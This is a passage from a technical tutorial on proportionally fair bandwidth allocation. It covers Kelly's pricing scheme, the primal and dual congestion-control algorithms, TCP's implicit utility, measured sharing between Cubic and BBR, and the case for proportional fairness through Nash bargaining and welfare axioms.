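Chiang's slides give the dual in this form. When the four conditions hold, the lowest bound equals the optimum, so the duality gap is zero.

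Suppose an operator of the original two-link network has reached the allocation $(0.3, 0.7, 0.7)$ and does not know the optimum. The sum of logarithms is −1.917. Setting each link's price to the reciprocal of its short-route user's rate gives $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$, and at those prices the bound $g$ is −1.906. So no feasible allocation can raise the sum by more than 0.011, and the true shortfall is 0.008.

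The dual also has only one unknown price per link, however many users there are. When a thousand users share one link, the dual has a single unknown, while the original problem has a thousand unknown rates.

Low and Lapsley valued the dual mainly because it separates the users. In the original problem, the capacity limits tie everyone's rates together, so solving it directly could require all the senders to coordinate. Once the prices are known, each user's rate depends only on that user's own utility and route price. A user does not need to know how many links are on the route, who else is using them or which one is congested. The remaining problem is to find the right prices, which the links can do with simple adjustment rules.

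### Users with several routes

Now suppose that a user can split traffic over several routes instead of using one fixed route, and let $x_r$ be the user's total rate. The objective is still the weighted sum of logarithms of the total rates, but condition 4 now applies to each route separately. Sending slightly more traffic along a route with a price below $w_r/x_r$ would raise the Lagrangian, as would sending slightly less along a route in use with a price above $w_r/x_r$. At the optimum, all routes that carry a user's traffic therefore have the same price, and no other route open to that user has a lower one. *Optimal flow control and routing in multi-path networks* (2003) includes an algorithm based on this fact. The route with the lowest price need not be the shortest, since three uncongested links can have a lower total price than one congested link.

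Suppose Ann can use either of two parallel links and Ben can use only the second, both with weight 1. If the capacities are 1 and 3, both links have a price of 0.5 and each person gets 2 units, with Ann filling the first link and taking one unit on the second. If the capacities are 3 and 1, the prices are 1/3 and 1, so Ann uses only the first link and gets 3 units to Ben's 1. Ben would use the first link at its lower price if he could, but he has no access to it.

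The total rates are still unique, by the same argument as before, but the split over routes may not be. If Ann and Ben can both use the same two links, each with a capacity of 1, they each get one unit in total. Ann can have the first link and Ben the second, or they can share both equally.

All this depends on being able to split traffic between links. Suppose three people of weight 1 must each choose one of those two links. The best allocation gives one person a whole link and the other two half a unit each. The links would then need prices of 1 and 2, and both people on the expensive link would want to switch to the cheap one. If either did, the prices would swap and the problem would return. No prices support this allocation, because without splitting, the feasible region is not convex. With splitting, everybody gets two thirds of a unit at a price of 1.5.

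### When the optimum is also max–min fair

An allocation is max–min fair if no user's rate can rise without lowering the rate of someone who has the same or less. Virtamo's *Fairness* gives a test for this when users always want more capacity. Every user must have a bottleneck, meaning a full link on their route where nobody else has a higher rate. With equal weights, a higher rate under proportional fairness means a lower route price, so a proportionally fair allocation is also max–min fair exactly when every user's route includes a full link on which nobody else has a lower route price.

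This always holds if the weights are equal and each user crosses just one link with a positive price, because everyone on such a link then has the same route price and so the same rate. The simplest case is a single shared link. Another is a large network in which each user's only congested link is the local one. The two-link network does not meet the condition, because the long-route user has a total route price of 3, while the other user on each link has a route price of 1.5.

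The two rules agree if each user's route has only one priced link, but they can also agree when routes have more. For example, three users can share a triangle of three links, each of capacity 1, with every user's route covering two links and every link carrying two users. Each link has a price of 1, so the prices on each route add up to 2, and both rules give every user half a unit. The rules differ when users who share a link have different total prices on the rest of their routes.

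## How can separate users reach the optimum without a central planner?

Calculating the prices in the previous section requires every user's weight. In Kelly's 1997 scheme, users set the weights themselves through the amounts they offer to pay. Each user solves a small problem about their own utility, and the network solves a problem that contains no utilities.

If user $r$ pays $w$ at a quoted price of $\lambda_r$ per unit of rate, they receive the rate $w/\lambda_r$. The *user problem* is to choose the payment that makes utility minus cost as large as possible:

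$$\text{maximise } U_r\!\left(\frac{w}{\lambda_r}\right) - w \quad \text{over } w \ge 0.$$

The network then uses the payments as weights. The *network problem* is the weighted proportional fairness problem:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_r w_r \log x_r \quad \text{subject to } Ax \le C,\; x \ge 0.$$

An equilibrium is a set of prices, payments and rates in which each user's payment solves that user's problem at the quoted price, the rates solve the network problem for those payments, and every user pays price times rate, $w_r = \lambda_r x_r$. Kelly proved that an equilibrium exists whenever the utilities are increasing and concave, and that its rates are a social optimum.

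The logarithm belongs to the network's rule and need not describe anybody's preferences. The users may have square-root utilities, or each a different function.

### Why the two problems fit together

In the user problem, a little more rate costs $\lambda_r$ per unit and adds $U_r'(x_r)$ per unit to the user's utility, so a user who buys any rate stops buying where $U_r'(x_r) = \lambda_r$. Assume for now that every user buys some.

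The optimality conditions of the network problem give $x_r = w_r/q_r$, where $q_r$ is the sum of the link prices $\mu_l$ along user $r$'s route. Since $w_r = \lambda_r x_r$, the quoted price $\lambda_r$ equals the route price $q_r$, and so $U_r'(x_r) = q_r$ for every user.

Let $y$ be any other feasible allocation. A concave function lies on or below each of its tangents, so

$$U_r(y_r) - U_r(x_r) \le U_r'(x_r)(y_r - x_r) = q_r (y_r - x_r).$$

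Summing over the users gives $\sum_r q_r (y_r - x_r)$ on the right-hand side. As shown in the previous section, this sum is never positive for a feasible $y$, so no feasible allocation has a higher aggregate utility than the equilibrium.

To show that an equilibrium exists, we can construct one from a social optimum $x$ for the users' real utilities. The proof that link prices exist for a sum of logarithms used only concavity, so $x$ has link prices too, with $U_r'(x_r) = q_r$ for every user with a positive rate. If each user is quoted the price $q_r$ and pays $w_r = x_r U_r'(x_r)$, then each is buying the amount that is best for them at that price, and $w_r/x_r = q_r$, as the network problem requires.

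This also explains why a logarithm works for users whose utilities are not logarithmic. The slope of $w_r \log x_r$ is $w_r/x_r$, which at the equilibrium equals the slope of the user's own utility. The two functions may differ elsewhere, but only the slopes matter at a maximum of a concave problem. Kelly points out in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* that every efficient allocation in his model solves the network problem for some choice of weights, so reaching the best one depends on the payments.

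### Two users with square-root utilities

Take one link of capacity 1 and two users with utilities $4\sqrt{x}$ and $2\sqrt{x}$. At price $\lambda$, the first user maximises $4\sqrt{w/\lambda} - w$, and the best payment is $4/\lambda$. The second user's best payment is $1/\lambda$. On a single link the price is the total of the payments divided by the capacity, so

$$\lambda = \frac{4}{\lambda} + \frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24.$$

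| | Payment | Rate | Utility | Utility minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 1.79 | 0.8 | 3.58 | 1.79 |
| Second user | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Total | 2.24 | 1 | 4.47 | 2.24 |

The slopes of the two utilities, $2/\sqrt{0.8}$ and $1/\sqrt{0.2}$, both equal 2.24, so moving capacity from one user to the other would not increase total utility. With equal weights, the network would have split the link evenly, and total utility would have been 4.24, about 5% lower.

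The operator sees two payments and never learns that the utility functions are square roots. If the first user's utility were $1.79 \log x$ instead, that user would also pay 1.79 and receive 0.8. The payment would be 1.79 at any price, because in this special case the weight is the coefficient in the user's utility function. Both users take the price as given, which is a strong assumption for one who buys four fifths of the link.

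### Users who pay nothing

The proof assumed that every user buys something. Kelly's original theorem also covered users who buy nothing, but it had a flaw in that case. It linked each quoted price to the network only through the equation $w_r = \lambda_r x_r$. When a user pays and receives nothing, this becomes $0 = \lambda_r \cdot 0$, which is true for any price.

Suppose two people share a link of capacity 1 and both have the utility $\log(1+x)$, whose slope falls from 1 at a rate of 0 to 1/2 at a rate of 1. The network sets a price per unit of 1/2 for the first person and 10 for the second. The first pays 1/2 for the whole link. The second pays nothing, since capacity is never worth more than 1 per unit to them. The network then maximises $\tfrac12 \log x_1$, which also gives the whole link to the first person. Every condition in the theorem holds, but aggregate utility is 0.69, while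 an even split would give 0.81.

Johari and Kelly later repaired the theorem by requiring each user's quoted price to equal the route price, whether or not the user buys anything. In the example, the second person is then quoted the link's price of 1/2 and would want a whole unit too, so the allocation is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium price is 2/3, at which each person buys half the link for 1/3. The proof above then extends to people who buy nothing, because they must have $U_r'(0) \le q_r$, which gives the same inequality as before.

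In his later papers, Kelly assumed that the slope of every utility function grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. Every user then buys some capacity at any price, so the difficulty does not arise.

### Adjusting the rates: the primal algorithm

A proof that an equilibrium exists does not show how to reach it. In the square-root example, suppose the network starts with a price of 1. The users pay 4 and 1, so the next price is 5. At that price they pay 0.8 and 0.2, so the price returns to 1 and the cycle repeats. If the network instead moves the price only halfway towards its new value each time, the price goes from 1 to 3, then 2.33, then 2.24, which is very close to equilibrium after three steps.

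Kelly and colleagues made the adjustment gradual and continuous, and proved that it works in a network of any shape. In their *primal algorithm* the users' rates change gradually, and each link produces a congestion signal that depends on its current load. When the traffic on link $l$ is $y$, the link marks a fraction $p_l(y)$ of the packets that cross it, and the function $p_l$ rises with the load. User $r$, with weight $w_r$, changes their rate according to

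$$\frac{dx_r}{dt} = \kappa_r\Big(w_r - x_r \sum_{l \in r} \mu_l\Big), \qquad \mu_l = p_l\big((Ax)_l\big),$$

where the sum runs over the links on the user's route and the positive constant $\kappa_r$ sets the speed of adjustment.

A user who sends $x_r$ packets per second receives about $x_r \sum \mu_l$ marks per second. The user only has to count marks to adjust this rate, which rises steadily when no marks arrive and falls a little with each mark. The rate stops changing when the user receives $w_r$ marks per second, which gives $x_r = w_r/\sum\mu_l$, the weight divided by the route price.

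To prove that the rates settle, consider the function

$$J(x) = \sum_r w_r \log x_r - \sum_l \int_0^{(Ax)_l} p_l(z)\,dz.$$

The first part is the proportional fairness objective. The second is a cost for each link that grows faster and faster as the link fills. The slope of $J$ in user $r$'s rate is $w_r/x_r - \sum_{l\in r}\mu_l$. Multiplying each slope by the speed at which that rate changes, and adding, gives the speed at which $J$ changes:

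$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \sum_r \frac{\kappa_r}{x_r}\Big(w_r - x_r\sum_{l\in r}\mu_l\Big)^2.$$

This is a sum of squares, so $J$ rises until every bracket is zero. Mathematicians call a function that rises in this way a Lyapunov function. Because $J$ is strictly concave and has a single peak, the rates converge to that peak from any starting point, even though no user can observe $J$.

The same proof covers users who choose their own weights. If each user keeps adjusting the payment to $w_r(t) = x_r(t)\,U_r'(x_r(t))$, the best payment at the charge they currently observe, then $U_r(x_r)$ replaces $w_r \log x_r$ in $J$. The slope becomes $U_r' - \sum\mu_l$, and $dJ/dt$ is again a sum of squares. The users and the network then solve Kelly's user and network problems at the same time, while traffic flows.

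The primal algorithm, however, maximises aggregate utility minus the link costs, and a gradual cost only approximates a fixed capacity. If each user of the two-link network has a weight of 0.1, and each link marks a fraction $y^\beta$ of its packets when its traffic is $y$, then the traffic on each link settles where $y^{\beta+1} = 0.15$.

| Steepness $\beta$ | Long-route user | Each short-route user | Traffic on each link |
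|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 99 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Exact optimum | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The long-route user gets half of what the others get in every row, as proportional fairness requires in this symmetrical network. But if marking starts early and rises slowly, most of the capacity goes unused. Heavier weights push the total towards or past the link's capacity, because the users tolerate more marks. A steep marking function keeps the traffic close to capacity for a wide range of weights.

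### Adjusting the prices: the dual algorithm

In the *dual algorithm*, the links do the gradual adjusting and the users respond at once. Each user sends at the rate $x_r = w_r/\sum_{l\in r}\mu_l$ for the current prices. Each link compares the traffic it receives with the traffic $s_l(\mu_l)$ that it aims to carry at its current price, and changes the price in proportion to the difference:

$$\frac{d\mu_l}{dt} = \kappa_l\Big(\sum_{r:\, l \in r} x_r - s_l(\mu_l)\Big).$$

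The price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when it does not. Economists call this process *tâtonnement*, French for groping. Here the Lyapunov function is

$$V(\mu) = \sum_r w_r \log\Big(\sum_{l\in r}\mu_l\Big) - \sum_l\int_0^{\mu_l}s_l(\eta)\,d\eta,$$

whose slope in each link's price is exactly that link's excess demand, so $V$ also rises at a rate that is a sum of squares. If each link aims for its full capacity at any positive price, then $s_l = C_l$ and $V$ becomes the dual objective of the previous section. The dual algorithm can therefore reach the exact optimum, where the primal version comes only close.

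Low and Lapsley worked with this exact version, for any increasing and strictly concave utilities, and in separate steps of the kind a computer would carry out. At each step, link $l$ replaces its price by

$$\max\big\{0,\; \mu_l + \gamma\,(\text{traffic on } l - C_l)\big\},$$

and each user picks the rate that maximises utility minus cost at the new route price. In Kelly's scheme people decide what to pay and receive whatever rate the network allocates, whereas here they decide their rates and pay whatever the network charges.

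Low and Lapsley proved that the rates approach the optimum from any starting point if the step size $\gamma$ is below $2/(\bar\alpha \bar L \bar S)$. Here $\bar L$ is the number of links on the longest route, $\bar S$ is the number of users on the most widely shared link, and $\bar\alpha$ is the largest value of $1/|U_r''|$, which measures how strongly users react to a price change. In the two-link network with logarithmic utilities and rates of at most 1, $\bar\alpha$ is 1 and the other two numbers are 2, so any step below 1/2 works. With a step of 1/4 and starting prices of 1, each price rises to 1.125, then 1.21, and reaches 1.44 after ten steps and 1.49 after twenty, approaching 1.5. Demand exceeds capacity throughout, and in a real network the excess would wait in a queue.

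Low and Lapsley also proved convergence when links and users update at different times and use outdated information, as long as the gaps between updates have an upper limit. The method needed links to know the senders' rates and senders to know the links' prices, and the Internet had no means of reporting either. In later work they reduced this communication by having links estimate demand themselves and report congestion with a single bit per packet.

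### What delay does to stability

The Lyapunov proofs for the differential equations assume that a sender learns about congestion at once, but a signal takes up to a full round trip to come back. Shakkottai and Srikant (2007), in *Network Optimization and Control*, warn that nobody can take the stability of the Internet for granted, because of this delay and because users keep arriving and leaving.

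A single equation is enough to show the danger. Let $u(t)$ be the gap between the current rate and its equilibrium value, and suppose that the sender corrects the gap in proportion to its size one round trip $T$ ago:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -k\,u(t-T).$$

If $kT = \pi/2$, then $u(t) = \sin(\pi t/2T)$ solves the equation, and the rate swings up and down forever with a period of four round trips. By the time a sender reacts to a rate that was too high, the rate has already come down, and the correction carries it too low. The swings die out if $kT$ is smaller and grow if it is larger.

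The same $\pi/2$ appears in results for whole networks. Kelly considered senders that limit the number of packets in transit, called the *window*, adding a constant $a$ to it for every acknowledged packet and cutting it by a fixed fraction for every mark. Their rates settle close to a weighted proportionally fair allocation. If every link marks a fraction $(y/C_l)^\beta$ of its packets, the equilibrium is stable when each sender has

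$$a < \frac{\pi}{2\beta}.$$

This condition follows from work by Glenn Vinnicombe, a control engineer at Cambridge, and holds for any mixture of round-trip times. Each sender can check it without knowing anything about the others, but it limits how closely the network can approximate the optimum. With $\beta = 9$, where the links in the table above were 83% full, $a$ can be up to 0.17. With $\beta = 99$, where they were 98% full, $a$ must be below 0.016, so senders have to respond about eleven times more gently.

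Vinnicombe's condition guarantees only that small disturbances die out. Ying, Dullerud and Srikant noted that earlier proofs of convergence from any starting point in the presence of delay covered only one sender on one link. They found sufficient conditions for such convergence in networks of any shape with unequal delays.

### What TCP maximises

Internet congestion control is older than this theory. In October 1986 the throughput of a link between the Berkeley campus and a laboratory 400 yards away fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second, because senders were transmitting more packets than the network could deliver (Low, 2017, *Analytical Methods for Network Congestion Control*). Two years later Van Jacobson published a remedy, which became part of TCP.

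Jacobson's sender adds $1/W$ to its window of $W$ packets for every acknowledgement and halves the window when a packet is lost. If a fraction $p$ of packets is lost, the window is steady when

$$\frac{1}{W}(1-p) = \frac{W}{2}\,p.$$

The rate is one window per round trip, $x = W/T$, so for small $p$

$$x \approx \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{2}{p}}.$$

We can read this as the solution to a user problem in which the loss rate $p$ is the price, so the user chooses $x$ to make $U'(x) = p$. Solving for $p$ gives $U'(x) = 2/(T^2x^2)$, and so $U(x) = -2/(T^2 x)$. (Kelly's *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* keeps the factor $1-p$ and gets a utility function based on the arctangent.) Low proves for a broad class of such algorithms that the equilibrium is the unique solution of a utility maximisation problem, although TCP was not designed to solve one.

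TCP's implicit utility is not logarithmic, so its optimum differs from proportional fairness. In the two-link network with equal round-trip times, the long-route user would get 0.41 of a unit, compared with 0.33 under proportional fairness. The round-trip time $T$ has a larger effect, since doubling it halves the sending rate at a given loss rate. If the long route takes twice as long as the short ones, its user would get 0.26.

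Kelly worried that this bias would distort how people build networks. Suppose a company can store copies of its files in either of two places. Users reach the first over two short, congested links, and the second over one short, congested link and one long, empty link. TCP gives faster downloads from the first place whenever the long link's round-trip time is more than about 2.5 times a short link's and each congested link loses fewer than half its packets. The company will then choose the first place, although this uses twice as much congested capacity.

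Some versions of TCP do correspond to logarithmic utilities. TCP Vegas treats queueing delay as the price, which senders estimate by comparing the current round-trip time with the shortest they have seen. Queues provide this price automatically, because a queue grows exactly when demand exceeds capacity, as the price does in the dual algorithm. Each sender's rate is inversely proportional to the total queueing delay, so the equilibrium is proportionally fair. Delay can again make the system unstable, and Kelly's sufficient condition for stability requires the total queueing delay to be at least $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the round-trip time for every congested link on the route.

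Kelly first argued that full queues would help to stabilise a network running Jacobson's TCP. He withdrew the argument after Srikant pointed out that it used the wrong kind of loss function. If links drop only the packets that overflow, the sufficient condition for stability limits each window to about three packets divided by the number of congested links, far smaller than the windows that fast connections need. TCP may still be stable when this condition fails, but the theory does not guarantee its stability at high speed.

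### How far present-day senders depart from the rule

Most senders no longer run Jacobson's algorithm. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) reports that Cubic is the Internet's dominant algorithm, that the first version of BBR is also widely used, and that BBRv3 runs on google.com and YouTube. Like Jacobson's algorithm, Cubic slows down when packets are lost. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates the available bandwidth and the shortest round-trip time and is designed to keep just enough data in transit to fill the link.

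Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, compared these algorithms with proportional fairness on an emulated network of three 100-megabit-per-second links in a row. Each link carried one connection of its own, and a fourth connection crossed all three. Proportional fairness gives the long connection 25 megabits per second and each of the others 75, while max–min fairness gives every connection 50. Cubic and BBRv3 came close to the proportionally fair ratio, and BBRv3 did so at every buffer size tested.

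That is a better match than the theory predicts. With equal round-trip times, Jacobson's formula would give the long connection about 37 megabits. All four connections had the same round-trip time when the network was empty, but the long one's packets waited in three queues, which probably lowered its share towards 25. The agreement may therefore be partly due to chance, and it was found in one arrangement of links.

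Separate users do not reach the proportionally fair split on a single link when their round-trip times differ, because their algorithms' rates depend on those times and the proportionally fair split does not. Mazilu and colleagues fixed one connection's round trip at 20 milliseconds and raised the other's in steps to 200. Cubic divided the link unequally, most of all when the link's buffer was small. The result for BBRv3 depended on the buffer. With a buffer equal to the bandwidth-delay product, which is the amount of data in transit when the link is just full, the connection with the longer round trip starved the shorter one, reversing TCP's old bias toward shorter round trips.

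Even with identical round trips, the outcome could depend on when a connection began, whereas in the models of Kelly and of Low and Lapsley the final rates do not depend on the starting point. With buffers of four times the bandwidth-delay product, a second BBRv3 connection sometimes started just after the first had paused to measure the round-trip time. It then found little free bandwidth, underestimated the link's capacity and never got a fair share. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, found that BBRv3 connections shared well with one another in both small and large buffers, but they used ten senders and much longer runs, so the two results may not conflict.

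The largest departures occur when different algorithms share a link. Kelly showed that a mixture of algorithms still has a Lyapunov function, and so a definite equilibrium, if all the senders respond to the same congestion signals, but Cubic and BBR respond to different ones. Sarpkaya and colleagues tested a 2019 model of the first BBR, in which BBR's share depends on a cap on the data in transit and not on the number of competitors. If the buffer is eight times the bandwidth-delay product, the model predicts that a single BBR connection gets a little over half the link, whether it competes with one Cubic connection or nine. With equal weights, it would get a tenth of the link when competing with nine. Against one loss-based connection, the model's typical error was about 7 percentage points of the link's capacity.

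BBRv3 behaves better, though not consistently. Mazilu and colleagues found that it dominated Cubic in small buffers, especially when round trips were long. Sarpkaya and colleagues, with round trips of 30 to 40 milliseconds, measured a nearly equal split in small buffers and a larger share for Cubic in large ones. They suggest that round-trip time explains the difference, because Cubic needs many round trips to recover from a loss, so it recovers slowly over long distances. Neither of the two models they tested predicted BBRv3's share in large buffers.

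The sender's computer can also affect how bandwidth is shared. In *2BRobust* (2026), two virtual machines that were short of processor time shared a 100-megabit link, one running Cubic and the other a version of BBRv3 patched to cope with the shortage. Cubic still took 60% to 75% of the bandwidth.

Sometimes the users' sending rates never settle. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) describes how Cubic's window alternates between a low and a high value each time BBR stops to measure the round-trip time. The paper therefore calculates upper and lower bounds on BBR's share of the link and compares them with experiments in 27 network configurations.

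## Why treat this allocation as the social optimum?

In Kelly's scheme, users' payments set the weights, and the resulting allocation maximises aggregate utility whatever the users' utility functions are. Much of the later work drops the payments, gives every user the same weight and still treats the result as the best allocation. Without payments as evidence of what capacity is worth to each user, that choice needs its own justification. Economists offer three: the users may have logarithmic utilities, they might have agreed on this allocation if they had bargained, or they would have bought it in a market where everyone had the same budget.

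### Does the logarithm describe users or a planner?

If user $r$'s utility is $w_r \log x_r$, the weighted sum of logarithms is the aggregate utility, and the proportionally fair allocation is the social optimum by definition. Real users may not have such utilities. The logarithm implies that going from 1 to 2 megabits per second is worth as much as going from 50 to 100, which fits Shenker's conjecture that extra capacity matters most on slow connections. It also implies that a user spends the same amount on capacity at any price. Because the logarithm falls without limit as the rate approaches zero, no sum of money could compensate a user for losing the connection, which is hard to believe of anyone who could use a neighbour's connection instead.

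Yaïche, Mazumdar and Rosenberg objected in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Allocation and Pricing in Broadband Networks* (2000) that we know users' utilities only qualitatively, so a theory built on them cannot give concrete numbers. We cannot infer those utilities from the behaviour of congestion control either. TCP Vegas shares capacity as if its users had logarithmic utilities, and Jacobson's TCP as if they had utilities of the form $-1/x$, though the same people may well use both. Kelly therefore writes only that such systems act "as if" users had certain utilities.

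The logarithm can instead express a planner's choice. Suppose that person $r$ gets utility $u_r$, and that the planner maximises $\sum_r \log u_r$, so that a gain counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot. With $n$ people, this is the same as maximising the geometric mean

$$\Big(\prod_r u_r\Big)^{1/n},$$

which economists call the Nash welfare. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, present it as a compromise between adding utilities, which can neglect how unhappy some people are, and maximising the lowest utility, which can be very wasteful.

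These two uses of the logarithm can give different answers for the same users. If everyone in the two-link network has the utility $\sqrt{x}$, maximising the sum of utilities gives the long-route user a fifth of a unit. Maximising Nash welfare gives that user a third, the proportionally fair share, because $\log\sqrt{x} = \tfrac12 \log x$.

To maximise the sum of people's utilities, a planner has to compare them in a common unit such as money, though Johari points out that a dollar matters more to some people than to others. A planner who maximises the product needs no common unit, because changing one person's unit leaves the best allocation the same. But the planner does need to know where each person's utility is zero, because moving the zero can change that allocation.

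Plaut (2019), in *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation*, lists six conditions that a reasonable measure of welfare might meet. For example, it should treat everybody alike and should prefer more equal distributions, other things being equal. Its ranking of allocations should also stay the same if everyone's utility is multiplied by the same factor. Apart from relabelling the scale, the measures that meet all six are

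$$\Big(\sum_r u_r^\rho\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \le 1,$$

with Nash welfare as the limiting case when $\rho$ approaches zero. If we also require the ranking to stay the same when only one person's utility is multiplied, Nash welfare is the only measure left. It therefore suits a planner who thinks that units of utility cannot be compared between people. A planner who thinks that a megabit for one user can be compared with a megabit for another has less reason to choose it.

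### What would the users agree to?

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash arrived at the same product without assuming a planner. He considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but must agree on how. Each person's utility function represents their preferences between lotteries as well as between guaranteed outcomes, which determines the function except for its zero and unit. Nash set both utilities to zero at the outcome where the two fail to agree. The possible agreements form a set $S$ of utility pairs, which is convex because the two people can agree to choose between agreements by lottery.

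Nash did not model the haggling. He stated conditions that the outcome should satisfy, now usually listed as four axioms:

1. *Efficiency:* no other available agreement is better for both people.
2. *Scale invariance:* the agreement does not depend on the zero or unit we choose for either person's utility.
3. *Symmetry:* if the two people's situations are identical, they get the same utility.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the choice stays the same.

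Only one rule satisfies all four, and it chooses the agreement with the largest product $u_1u_2$. To prove this, choose the units so that the agreement with the largest product is $(1,1)$. Then no agreement $(a,b)$ in $S$ has $a + b > 2$. If one did, moving a small fraction $t$ of the way towards it from $(1,1)$ would give the product

$$\big(1 + t(a-1)\big)\big(1 + t(b-1)\big) = 1 + t(a+b-2) + t^2(a-1)(b-1),$$

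which is more than 1 when $t$ is small enough. The whole of $S$ therefore lies on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$.

We can enclose $S$ in a large square that has one side on that line and is unchanged when the two people are swapped. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require the choice to be $(1,1)$. Removing the points outside $S$ leaves $(1,1)$ available, so by independence it is also the choice from $S$. Scale invariance lets us return to the original units.

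The condition $a + b \le 2$ is the proportional fairness test from earlier, since $(a-1) + (b-1)$ is the sum of the proportional changes when moving from $(1,1)$ to $(a,b)$.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack trade their belongings without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

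Massoulié credits Stefanescu and Stefanescu with extending the result to any number of network users. If each user's utility is proportional to their rate and everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree, the product of the gains is proportional to the product of the rates, so the bargaining solution is the proportionally fair allocation with equal weights.

The first condition is about risk. A user whose utility is proportional to their rate is indifferent between half a unit for certain and an even chance of a whole unit or nothing. People who dislike risk do worse. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, considers the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff $t$ between 0 and 1, with utilities $1-t$ and $t$. They settle on a tariff of 1/2, but if the candidate is averse to risk, with utility $\sqrt{t}$, they settle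 on 1/3. Similarly, if two users of a link have utilities $x$ and $\sqrt{x}$, the second gets only a third of it.

The bargaining and logarithmic-utility arguments cannot both apply to the same users. If utility is proportional to rate, maximising the sum of utilities means maximising total traffic, which gives the long-route user nothing. If utility is logarithmic, a rate of zero has a utility of minus infinity, so the gains from agreeing are infinite and we cannot compare their products. With the utility $\log(1+x)$, which is zero at a rate of zero, we can maximise either the sum or the product of utilities in the two-link network, but neither gives proportional fairness. The sum is largest when the long-route user gets nothing, and the product is largest when that user gets 0.35.

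Nash meant his solution as a prediction about rational bargainers. Kıbrıs describes some support for this from a game in which two people take turns proposing how to divide something that loses value with each refusal. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved in 1986 that the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution as the players become more patient. If each refusal reduces the value by 10%, the first proposer asks for 53% and the other person accepts. If the reduction is 1%, the first proposer asks for 50.3%. But the users of a network do not negotiate, so as a standard for networks the solution has to be read as what a fair arbitrator would recommend.

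### What if the users fail to agree?

A rate of zero for everyone is a strange fallback for the two-link network. If the long-route user left, the two short-route users could each fill a link and get a whole unit instead of two thirds, so they would have no reason to give the long-route user anything. The zero fallback makes sense only if the operator would keep the network closed until everyone agreed, or if the arbitrator starts from the principle that nobody has a prior claim to capacity.

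Yaïche and colleagues considered users with a guaranteed minimum rate $m_r$, which they treated as the fallback. The bargaining solution then maximises the product of the excess rates $x_r - m_r$, and its conditions are the same as for proportional fairness except that

$$x_r = m_r + \frac{1}{q_r},$$

where $q_r$ is the route price. (If the user also has a maximum rate, the formula applies only up to that rate.)

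Suppose the long-route user has a guarantee of 0.2. The proportionally fair rate is already 0.33, so the guarantee would have no effect as a lower limit. As a fallback in bargaining, however, it raises the user's rate to 0.47, because the user keeps 0.2 and gets a third of the remaining 0.8 of each link.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier case of a person who shares a link and already has half a unit from another provider. That person keeps the half unit with or without an agreement, so it is part of the fallback and does not count as a gain. If each person's utility is proportional to their total rate, Nash's solution splits the shared link equally.

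When users have different budgets, Yaïche and colleagues multiply the logarithm of each user's rate above the minimum by that user's budget. If two users share the same links and one has twice the other's budget, the user with the larger budget gets twice as much capacity above the minimum. Weighting by budget gives up the symmetry axiom. The other three axioms allow any set of weights, which Kıbrıs interprets as bargaining power, so an operator cannot use those axioms to choose the weights.

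### The dispute over independence

Critics have objected most to the independence axiom. Suppose two users share a link of capacity 1, and the second user's equipment can receive at most half a unit. This limit removes only allocations that gave the second user more than half, so by independence each user still gets half. The second user now receives their maximum, while the first receives only half of theirs.

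In a passage reproduced in *Independence and Implementation* (2011), the economist William Thomson argues that such removals seem relevant to what is fair. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of axioms leads to a different unique solution. Their rule gives everyone the same fraction of their own maximum gain, which here means two thirds for the first user and one third for the second.

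Thomson also gives Nash's reply, that bargainers seldom know exactly which agreements are possible and compare a proposal only with similar ones. Two users deciding between 0.50 and 0.45 need not consider whether one of them could have received 0.9. Nash also argued in 1950 that two people who consider an agreement fair should be willing to promise not to seek certain other agreements. This argument works for options that both people give up willingly, but is less convincing when one of them has lost options through no choice of their own.

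The dispute over independence of irrelevant alternatives matters less if the choice is made by a planner who maximises a fixed measure of welfare, because the planner will make the same choice from a smaller set if that choice is still available. Nakamura (2025) makes this point in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, and adds that scale invariance is then the doubtful axiom. That doubt applies to networks, where rates have a common unit and a planner can easily compare them.

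Nydegger and Owen's *Two-Person Bargaining* also raised doubts about scale invariance by testing the axioms on thirty pairs of people. The subjects' choices were consistent with symmetry and independence but regularly violated scale invariance, perhaps because the subjects compared their utilities with each other whenever they could. The result is evidence against the axiom as a description of behaviour, though a small laboratory experiment cannot determine what is fair.

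We can do without the independence axiom but still need scale invariance. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti replaces independence with a principle of justice under which one outcome is better than another if it leaves everyone better off once people are allowed to swap places. Take the splits $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ of a single link. If utility equals rate, neither is better by this principle. But if we double the second user's utility, the splits are worth $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. Swapping places in the even split gives $(1, 0.5)$, which is better for both users than $(0.8, 0.4)$. If units do not matter, the even split must also be better in the original units. With a suitable change of units, the same argument rules out any split whose product of rates is smaller than the even split's.

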